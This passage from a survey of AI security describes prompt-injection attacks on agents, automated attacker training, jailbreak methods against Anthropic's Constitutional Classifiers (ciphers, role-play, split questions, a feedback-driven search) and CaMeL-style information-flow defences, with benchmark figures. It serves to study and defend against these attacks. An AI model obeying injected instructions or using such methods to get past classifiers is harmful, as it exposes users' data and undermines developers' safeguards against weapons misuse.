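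| GPT-6 Luna | No | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | No | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 71.4% | 95.4% |

OpenAI's tests had found an attack success rate of 2.94% on Luna and ranked it as the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models. Part of the gap may come from reasoning effort, which Yin and colleagues set to medium and Wallace and colleagues set to roughly high. The tasks also differed. But a large part of the gap is probably due to the attackers, since one that learns Luna's own weaknesses is a harder test than one trained on earlier models. Yin and colleagues' main tests cover only Luna and Terra, so they don't contradict OpenAI's results for Sol.

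In the same experiments, two existing methods for training attackers and a fixed attack all had a success rate of 0% on Luna and Terra. Anyone who had tested only with those would have wrongly concluded that both models were secure.

The attacker's success against GPT-6 Luna shows that it had learned something more general than the quirks of its training targets. Its lower success rate there doesn't show that GPT-6 Luna is twice as robust as its predecessor, because of the two, the attacker had trained only against the predecessor. Extra training against Muse Spark 1.2 raised the share of cases it broke on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%.

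### More attacks or more kinds of attack

He and colleagues tested whether a better attacker always produces better training data. They ran two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer broke 33% of the tasks and collected 4,282 successful attacks, while PISmith broke 69% and collected 7,132. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection. They tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies and recorded the success rate of whichever attack did best.

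With reinforcement learning, the larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence. The best attack succeeded on 19 test cases (47.5%) against the copy trained on PISmith's 7,132 attacks, and on 11 (27.5%) against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's 4,282. There were only 40 test cases, and Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The success rates would therefore probably be lower on ordinary tasks.

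They repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, imitation, in which the model learns to copy what it did when there was no attack. They also added a third collection, from PIPETTE's own attacker.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
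| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collection did worse than RL-Hammer's in three of the four rows, but the difference is large only in the first row and is one or two test cases in the others. More successful attacks therefore don't guarantee a better defence, but these results are too weak to show that such attacks usually make it worse.

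He and colleagues think the attackers kept reusing a few strategies, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both attackers have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording rather than strategy. RL-Hammer could satisfy its version by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE's attacker gets an extra reward for variety of strategy. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, and an algorithm reduces these descriptions to a set of basic strategies. Another model then rates how well the known strategies explain each new attack, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The extra reward is

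r = A × (1 − E)

where A is 1 if the attack succeeds and E is the rating. A reworded version of an old attack has an E near 1 and earns almost nothing extra. The list of strategies grows during training, so a new trick stops paying once the attacker has used it for a while.

PIPETTE's collection gave the best defence in every row. It was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of number. The researchers also haven't checked the ratings against human judgement. Damianakis and Psounis cite a related experiment, also led by He, which also suggests that variety matters. Adding attacks that clustered on two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

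The full PIPETTE method also did well on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. A search with up to 248 attempts broke 70% of the 40 cases when the model had no defence, 30% with an earlier trained defence called SecOPD and 5% with PIPETTE. However, the search used a small attacker model, and PIPETTE's 5% could rise under a stronger one. Yin and colleagues' trained attacker broke 87% of AgentDyn's cases within ten tries against the same SecOPD model, even though it had not trained against that model.

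PIPETTE also differs from self-play because it makes only one pass. Its attacker searches for weaknesses in the unprotected model, and the defender then trains on what the attacker found. The method therefore misses weaknesses that appear only after this training.

### GPT-6, Gemini and Claude

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, describes the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no figures. For a rough comparison, GPT-6 Sol failed about 2.9% of indirect tests and 0.01% of direct ones in the October results that Cross reported, compared with 3.8% and 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tests were similar, progress on indirect injections has been modest.

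Google DeepMind began training on automatically generated attacks earlier. It built an automated attacker because finding weaknesses by hand was slow and inefficient (Google DeepMind, 2025). SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks did better than the original ones against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases, and that Google then used the automated attacker's injections to train Gemini 2.5 to ignore such attacks and carry on with the user's request. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the attacker for Gemini 4 is rewarded for new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings, much as in PIPETTE.

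Anthropic's published scores for Claude measure finished models and don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. An outside test suggests that one of these models, Claude Haiku 5.5, strongly resists attacks. When Damianakis and Psounis ran Yin and colleagues' attacker against it, the attacker succeeded in five of 97 AgentDojo scenarios. On the full AgentDojo benchmark, Yin and colleagues had succeeded in 30% of cases against GPT-5.6 Terra within ten tries. The comparison favours Claude because the attacker had trained against Terra and never against Claude.

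This kind of training can also go wrong. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, that training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted into the chat.

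## Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs: Constitutional Classifiers

A developer can also use separate classifiers to check what users send and what the model writes, which, unlike adversarial training, leaves the model itself unchanged. The prompt injection filters in Nasr and colleagues' retest worked this way, and attackers got past them. Anthropic's system, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers*, has the narrower aim of stopping users from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

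### Why the target is a universal jailbreak

A universal jailbreak is a single prompting method that gets detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on these because they were worried about people without scientific training who want to make a weapon. Such a person needs help with many steps and usually can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten is of little use to them.

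If a process has ten steps and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation, with the 60% taken from the best attacker in their tests, to argue that imperfect safeguards could still greatly reduce the help a model gives. The calculation favours the defender because it treats the steps as independent, when a method that works on one is likely to work on similar ones, and because the attacker may find the missing steps elsewhere.

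### From written rules to training data

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language describing what is allowed and what is forbidden. Explaining school chemistry is allowed, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is not. The rules become a classifier as follows:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions covering every category in the rules, then writes harmless and harmful answers to them.
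2. A second model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Further models translate and paraphrase the examples, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model invents new attacks from descriptions of existing techniques.
5. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text and train the classifiers on everything.

To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules and regenerates the training data. The allowed categories are meant to limit over-refusal by teaching the classifier the boundary between harmless and harmful chemistry.

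### How the two classifiers work

The input classifier is a language model trained to label a whole prompt as harmful or harmless. It is also trained to block attempts to agree on a code with the model it protects, because the output classifier receives only the answer and might not recognise a coded one.

The output classifier works while the answer is being written. After every token, it estimates the probability that the full answer will turn out to be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there. Its training loss is

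L = λ · L_text + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the estimate of y after t tokens. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is large when pₜ is far from y. L_text is the usual next-token prediction loss, added with weight λ to discourage overfitting.

During training, pₜ gradually changes from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far. Using the highest estimate matches how the system behaves in use, because a lower estimate later can't restore an answer the system has already cut off.

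Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of attackers' prompts to measure what each part of the defence contributed. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both the input and output classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

### Tests of the first system

| Test | Attackers | Effort | Result |
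|---|---|---|---|
| Private programme, prototype | 183 active participants | About 4,700 hours | Nobody answered all ten questions |
| Automated test, improved version | 10,000 generated prompts | – | 4.4% succeeded, against 86% without classifiers |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 participants | About 3,700 hours | Four answered all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |

For the private programme, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer qualified if it was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. A language model judged the level of detail by checking answers against a list of key facts. Of 113 submitted reports, nine contained qualifying answers to more than six questions. When answers had to be as detailed as those from the model without safeguards, no report contained qualifying answers to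 more than five.

The best attackers mostly exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got answers so long that they matched items on the list. These attackers were gaming a proxy, so the reports probably overstate how much dangerous help they got. But the prototype was far too strict to sell, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

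The improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and checking the text required 23.7% more compute. That version covered only chemical weapons, and the same methods refused about 1.74% of traffic when the rules covered all four kinds of weapon. The automated test used a fixed set of attacks, although it included types left out of training. The researchers had set the thresholds to catch as much of their jailbreak dataset as possible, so the 4.4% jailbreak success rate may be too low.

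Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the week-long public challenge. The system withstood attacks for five days, but in the last two days four participants got it to answer all eight questions. One had a universal jailbreak and another came close. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for dangerous words. Participants had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, which it would not do in normal service.

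### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

A refusal rate below half a percent sounds negligible, but it has to be set against how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones stops

- 0.95 × 100 = 95 harmful requests
- 0.004 × 999,900 ≈ 4,000 harmless requests

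Only about 2.3% of the blocked requests are harmful. In general, if a share b of requests is harmful, the filter catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the harmful share of what it blocks is

cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

When harmful requests are rare, a classifier's false alarm rate matters much more than its catch rate. Among a million requests, 100 of them harmful, raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% stops five more harmful requests, while lowering the false alarm rate from 0.4% to 0.05% avoids flagging about 3,500 harmless ones.

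Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more on questions about chemistry, so the false alarms fall mostly on chemists and chemistry students, even though the filter adds few refusals on average.

### What the successor changed

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first attacked the earlier design again and found two general weaknesses. An attacker could get past the input classifier by splitting a forbidden question into scattered, harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. An attacker could also get past the output classifier, which did not receive the question, by having the model answer in disguised terms that made sense only alongside it.

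The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It needed about 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce this, they added a smaller classifier that screens every exchange first and passes on only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic. This first stage can tolerate many false alarms because a flagged exchange is checked again rather than refused immediately.

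In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. As the main model writes, its layers produce activations, and the probe computes a weighted sum of them:

zₜ = w · hₜ + b

where hₜ is the activations at token t, and w and b are learned. A high zₜ suggests harm. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe is almost free. In the paper's example, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

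Like any system that judges unfinished text, the probe may be given two answers that begin identically, only one of which goes on to become harmful. If every token counts equally, training pushes the probe towards 50% on the shared opening, though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens, then weight each position's loss in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ sets how sharply the weights differ. Positions that look harmless then count for little, and the loss heavily penalises confident false alarms.

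The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier, and the final score combines the scores from both. They make fairly different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone.

People then attacked each design by trying to get answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack method counts as a serious break here if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

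| Design | Computation, relative to the old design | Serious breaks | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

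The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. Attackers spent over 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, but one serious break in 198,000 attempts is too few to rank it against the other designs. The same number of attempts would have produced an average of 1.7 breaks at the third design's rate and only 3.7 at the old design's rate. The designs also guarded different models, and some of the questions changed. Outside the programme, experts with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the third design.

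Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop can't come from the new design, since the researchers' rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The 0.38% figure was also uncertain, because it was based on about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

### A new attack and two repairs

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated search that produced universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5. The search's only feedback was whether each attempt was blocked. Against Constitutional Classifiers, it took about 660,000 queries and $330. With some further prompting, answers to new questions about biological misuse scored an average of 68% on a checklist of technical details.

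The $330 figure does not include months of research, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. The institute also ran the attack using accounts exempt from bans. Both companies have since added specific countermeasures, but the institute doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough, because the search can adapt to them. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests.

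Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers meant to prevent its misuse in cyberattacks. Three days later, the US government restricted access to the model after learning that Amazon researchers had got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July.

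That figure covers one known technique, so it shows that the patch worked against that technique but is little evidence of how well the classifiers would stop a new one. The patch also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic had already set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would still be far from anything dangerous.

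People disagree about whether a break into that margin counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model soon after launch and that Anthropic rejected the claim. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily it becomes a real attack and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero.

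### How much effort a break takes

By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. If every system can be broken, the useful measurement is how much work it takes. The report compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one of them. The other took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

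The 40-fold figure compares only two systems, on one of the best-defended topics. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's work, gives five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. General capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in a public competition. The institute attributes the differences it saw mainly to how much work developers put into safeguards, although Panfilov and colleagues had found that more capable models were harder to jailbreak.

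*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the cost of a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks varied more than a hundredfold across four models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break.

Such a figure depends on which attacks the testers tried and what they were allowed to see. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of pre-launch testing. Some took only hours to find, but the testers had extensive inside access.

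### Why this differs from detecting adversarial images

Constitutional Classifiers look for the harmful content an attacker needs in the answer, unlike the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke, which looked for traces of an attack. Disguising that content tends to damage it. Cunningham and colleagues found that one disguise reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%. This difference suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that does less damage.

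The old lesson otherwise still applies, because the UK institute aimed its search directly at the defence, as Carlini and Wagner had with their attacks. The search needed no gradients, so keeping the weights secret was not enough to prevent the attack.

Most of what the image benchmarks left out happens around the classifier. An image classifier has to label every picture, but a chatbot can refuse nearly all requests close to the topic of nerve agents and still be useful to almost everyone. This works less well in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers both look for vulnerabilities, so refusing that broadly blocks a lot of legitimate work.

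Benchmarks also let the attacker try as often as the computing budget allows, without consequences, whereas failed attempts on a live service leave a record. If half of the institute's 660,000 queries had been flagged and the company closed an account after 100 flags, the attack would have needed 3,300 accounts. For Fable 5, Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the aim as making jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, then shutting down any that succeed.

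Checks made after a response can also tolerate more false alarms than a filter that blocks. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation just after it responds. At a 1% false alarm rate, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. In the earlier example, that rate would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations per million. That would be a lot of refusals if each flag blocked a response, but here the flags only help decide which conversations people review. Anthropic says the method has revealed large-scale misuse that its other checks missed, and has helped improve its other classifiers.

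A company can also retrain a classifier within weeks of learning about an attack, whereas published image defences usually stayed fixed while researchers attacked them. *State of Jailbreaks* describes how the UK institute found attacks on Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5, reported them and helped the companies fix the vulnerabilities. Such fixes help only if the defender hears about the attack before it does serious harm.

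A developer loses all of these advantages when it releases a model's weights. Whoever runs the model can switch off the classifiers and cheaply remove its trained refusals. The developer can't monitor traffic, close accounts or patch copies already downloaded. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Early evidence suggests that developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data, but it isn't clear how precisely this works. According to the UK institute's 2025 report, open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, so strong classifiers on a closed model may only delay wide access to a dangerous capability.

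## Limiting what an injected instruction can do: CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which assumes that a model can always be fooled and limits what the agent can then do. CaMeL fixes the agent's possible actions before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. Adversarial training and classifiers, by contrast, are meant to make hostile text less likely to fool the model.

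### Two models and an interpreter

The design extends one that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It has three parts:

- The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It doesn't read the emails, files or web pages that the program will use.
- The quarantined model reads that untrusted material and answers questions about it, such as which email address it contains. It can't call tools.
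- The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call.

Tracking tags in this way is called information-flow control. When a program combines two values, the result needs tags too. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the usual rules:

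readers(x + y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x + y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text made from both. Anyone who can write to either file could have influenced that text.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model might write this program:

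```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
name     = ask_quarantined("document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The interpreter then runs it:

1. It fetches the notes and tags them as untrusted, because other people can edit them.
2. It passes the notes to the quarantined model, which picks out an address and a document name. Both inherit the notes' tags.
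3. It fetches the document, whose tags list the people who may read it.
4. Before sending the email, it checks the tags against the policy. The policy might allow the email if the address belongs to someone who may already read the document. Otherwise, the interpreter refuses or asks the user.

Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that Debenedetti and colleagues used this example to show a flaw in his own original design. Separating the two models protects the program, but an attacker who can edit the notes can still change the address. The table shows what four hostile edits would do.

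| Change to the notes | Two models, no policy | With the policy above |
|---|---|---|
| An added order to forward the user's inbox | Nothing, because the program has no such step | Nothing |
| A stranger's address in place of Bob's | The stranger gets the document | The interpreter refuses or asks the user |
| The address of a colleague who may read the document | The colleague gets it | The colleague gets it |
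| The name of another document that Bob may read | Bob gets the wrong document | Bob gets the wrong document |

The last two edits contain only false information, with no instruction. The tags show that the address came from the notes, but not whether it is Bob's. The damage such edits can do depends on how much the policy permits. If it allowed documents to be sent to any address at the user's company, for example, a dishonest employee could get a confidential document by editing one line.

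### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the guarantee precisely. Write u for the user's request, P(u) for the program written from it, and d for all the untrusted data the agent reads. Then, for every possible d:

- the agent's tool calls follow a path that already exists in P(u), a property called control-flow integrity
- every tool call satisfies the policy.

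The data can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch. This holds however clever the attack is and however many times the attacker tries, provided that four assumptions hold:

- The request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. A user who pastes hostile text into the request gives it to the privileged model.
- The program reflects what the user wanted and leaves untrusted data no unnecessary choices.
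- The tags are right when data enters the system, and the interpreter carries them forward correctly.
- The policy forbids the calls that would do harm.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a program that gave untrusted data too much control over tool calls. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so instructions in the file could trigger any of them. Control-flow integrity held because the program was fixed in advance, but this placed almost no limit on what an injected instruction could do. Two attacks succeeded this way in runs without policies.

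They also found errors in how the interpreter carries tags. CaMeL updates a variable's tag only on the branch that runs. Suppose a program sets "rich" to true and changes it to false only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that change, so "rich" never gets a secret tag. The program can then send an email that depends on "rich", which reveals something about the balance. This is hard to exploit because an attacker normally can't choose the program, but it shows that the guarantee depends on details of the code. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound, but Garby and colleagues built an alternative interpreter with machine-checked proofs.

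### Comparison with randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which certifies that an image classifier's answer won't change, also covers attacks that nobody has invented. The two guarantees limit different things.

| | Randomised smoothing | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may change | The input, by up to a fixed distance | Untrusted data, in any way |
| What stays fixed | The model's prediction | The possible sequences of actions, and the policy on each |
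| What can still go wrong | The prediction was wrong from the start | A permitted action uses false information |
| Certainty | A chosen confidence, such as 99.9% | Every run, if the assumptions hold |

In Bob's case, CaMeL restricts what the agent can do with the extracted address, whatever the attacker changes it to. A guarantee like smoothing's would keep the address the same only after a small change to the notes, which is little help when the attacker can replace the whole line.

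A useless system can easily achieve either guarantee. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" never changes its answer, and Dongol (2026) notes in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that a monitor which refuses every call is trivially secure. Security results therefore mean little unless they are reported with the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes.

### Results on AgentDojo

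CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Visual Summary's *CaMeL*, an unofficial summary of the paper. None of 949 attacks succeeded when the model was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Other researchers have confirmed CaMeL's security but measured a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* reports an adapted run of CaMeL. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open models, and Garby and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2.

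| Run | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 0 of 949 | 77% | 84% undefended |
| *SecureClaw* (2026) | 0 of 629 | 30% | – |
| Xu and colleagues | 20 of 13,935 | 25% | 59% undefended |
| Garby and colleagues | 0 of 231 | 38% | 67% with policies off |

Part of the loss in Xu and colleagues' test came from weak models, since 13 of the 15 tested had 12 billion parameters or fewer. On one model, 68% of runs ended without a working program. One small model accounted for 17 of the 20 successful attacks.

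The loss in Garby and colleagues' test came from the policies, which ruled out many legitimate tasks. The gain in security looks small by comparison, since only five of 622 attacked runs on two models let an attack through with policies off. However, the benchmark's fixed attacks are mostly instructions, which the program already blocks. The test therefore probably understates what an attacker could do by planting false data, which only a policy can stop.

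CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median AgentDojo task on GPT-4o took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence. Xu and colleagues measured 94,000 tokens per task with CaMeL and 28,000 without a defence. The increase is partly because CaMeL can prompt the model to repair a faulty program up to ten times.

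CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less with stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without policies on 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four others. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points on the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planning should continue to reduce this loss, but it can't help agents complete tasks that a policy forbids.

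### Writing the policies

Willison worries that users and companies will struggle to write good security policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden.

One response is to use general rules. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, has two. The first lets an agent take a consequential action only if untrusted data influenced neither the choice of action nor its details. The second lets it send information only to people permitted to read it. The first rule would stop the email to Bob, because his address came from the notes. A looser version of that rule requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted data in the body of the message.

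Having a model write the rules saves work but introduces errors. Progent has the agent's own model list the permissions each request needs. In Xu and colleagues' tests, attacks got past these lists on 14 of 15 models, and the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell from 59% to 44%. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes the same problem in coding agents. Permissions that are too narrow block necessary work, and permissions that are too broad, such as access to a whole directory when the task needs one file, leave room for an attack.

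Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, derives its policy from the tool descriptions by fixed rules. Any detail that determines whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient or an amount, must exactly match a value in the user's request. None of the 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded, and each task took 17,000 tokens, fewer than with no defence. But CapLite completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, about as many as CaMeL. It would also have to ask the user about Bob's address, which appears only in the notes.

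### Asking the user

People who see many approval requests may start to accept them without reading. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) includes this fatigue in a simulation. The chance that a reviewer catches a harmful action is

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

where L is the average number of harmless approval requests per task, and k counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the earlier requests in the same task. A fresh reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions. With L at 2 and k at 5, the figure is 25%. These constants are assumptions, so the formula illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it.

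Approvals can fail even when the user reads them carefully. Dongol gives an example in which Alice approves a reply, but the system treats this as permission to send the next email, whatever it says. An injected instruction can use that permission to send her private data before the real reply goes out. If the approval covers only the exact recipient and text, the system rejects the injected email. Dongol's machine-checked proofs show that this stops the leak to an attacker who sees only the messages. An attacker who can also measure their timing may still learn whether the private data matched the approved reply.

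Another way to reduce fatigue is for the agent to ask the user questions before it reads anything untrusted. COBRA (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*) does this when a request lacks an important detail. It asked in 20 of 22 such cases and asked no unnecessary questions in 11 cases where the request was complete. In a follow-up on 11 tasks, COBRA completed 10 when a simulated user supplied the missing value. When the user told it to use the value on file, it stopped safely but completed none. Bob's request is like the second case, because the user wants the agent to look up the address.

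### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contains. Sending the last three emails to a colleague is data-independent, but completing everything due today on a to-do list is not, because the list determines which tools the agent needs. CaMeL's programs can branch and loop, but they handle only the cases that the privileged model wrote into them. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper that recommends accepting this tradeoff and building agents that can't attempt arbitrary tasks.

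FIDES is more flexible because it plans one step at a time. It hides untrusted results in variables, and the planner can query a quarantined model about them and receive answers in a restricted format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 cases, too few to specify an arbitrary email address. A policy can therefore allow short answers to influence actions while blocking free text. However, even a single yes-or-no answer can do harm if it determines whether an invoice is paid.

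With suitable policies, FIDES blocked every injection in AgentDojo. Using OpenAI's o1 model, it completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner under the same kind of enforcement.

Garby and colleagues let their agent test its program in a simulated bank before running it on real data. The program can also specify in advance which untrusted values it will accept, such as payment details from a file the user named. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL completed with its policies on.

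Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's original evaluation had a failure of the same kind. Information-flow control can't prevent this, because the user has told the agent to trust a source that the attacker controls.

### Agents that instruct other agents

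Peters-Gill and colleagues used three agents, each running CaMeL, to show that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the group. A coordinator got information on job applicants from a database agent, summarised it, and passed the summary to a notification agent to send to Julie. The summary included an instruction hidden in the database. Because the summary was part of the notification agent's request, that agent's privileged model received the hidden instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the data to an outsider.

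Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On the 112 professional tasks, this further protection lowered completion by an average of 3.2 points.

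### Agents that use a screen

An agent that works through screenshots is harder to protect, because it usually decides each click by looking at the result of the last one. A policy also has little to check, because the same click can close a banner or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL by having the privileged model write a much larger program in advance. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen, a second check compares the description with what is expected at that point in the program, and the interpreter picks one of the prepared branches. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

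With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the system completed 28% of 109 computer tasks on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it called the planner again at every step.

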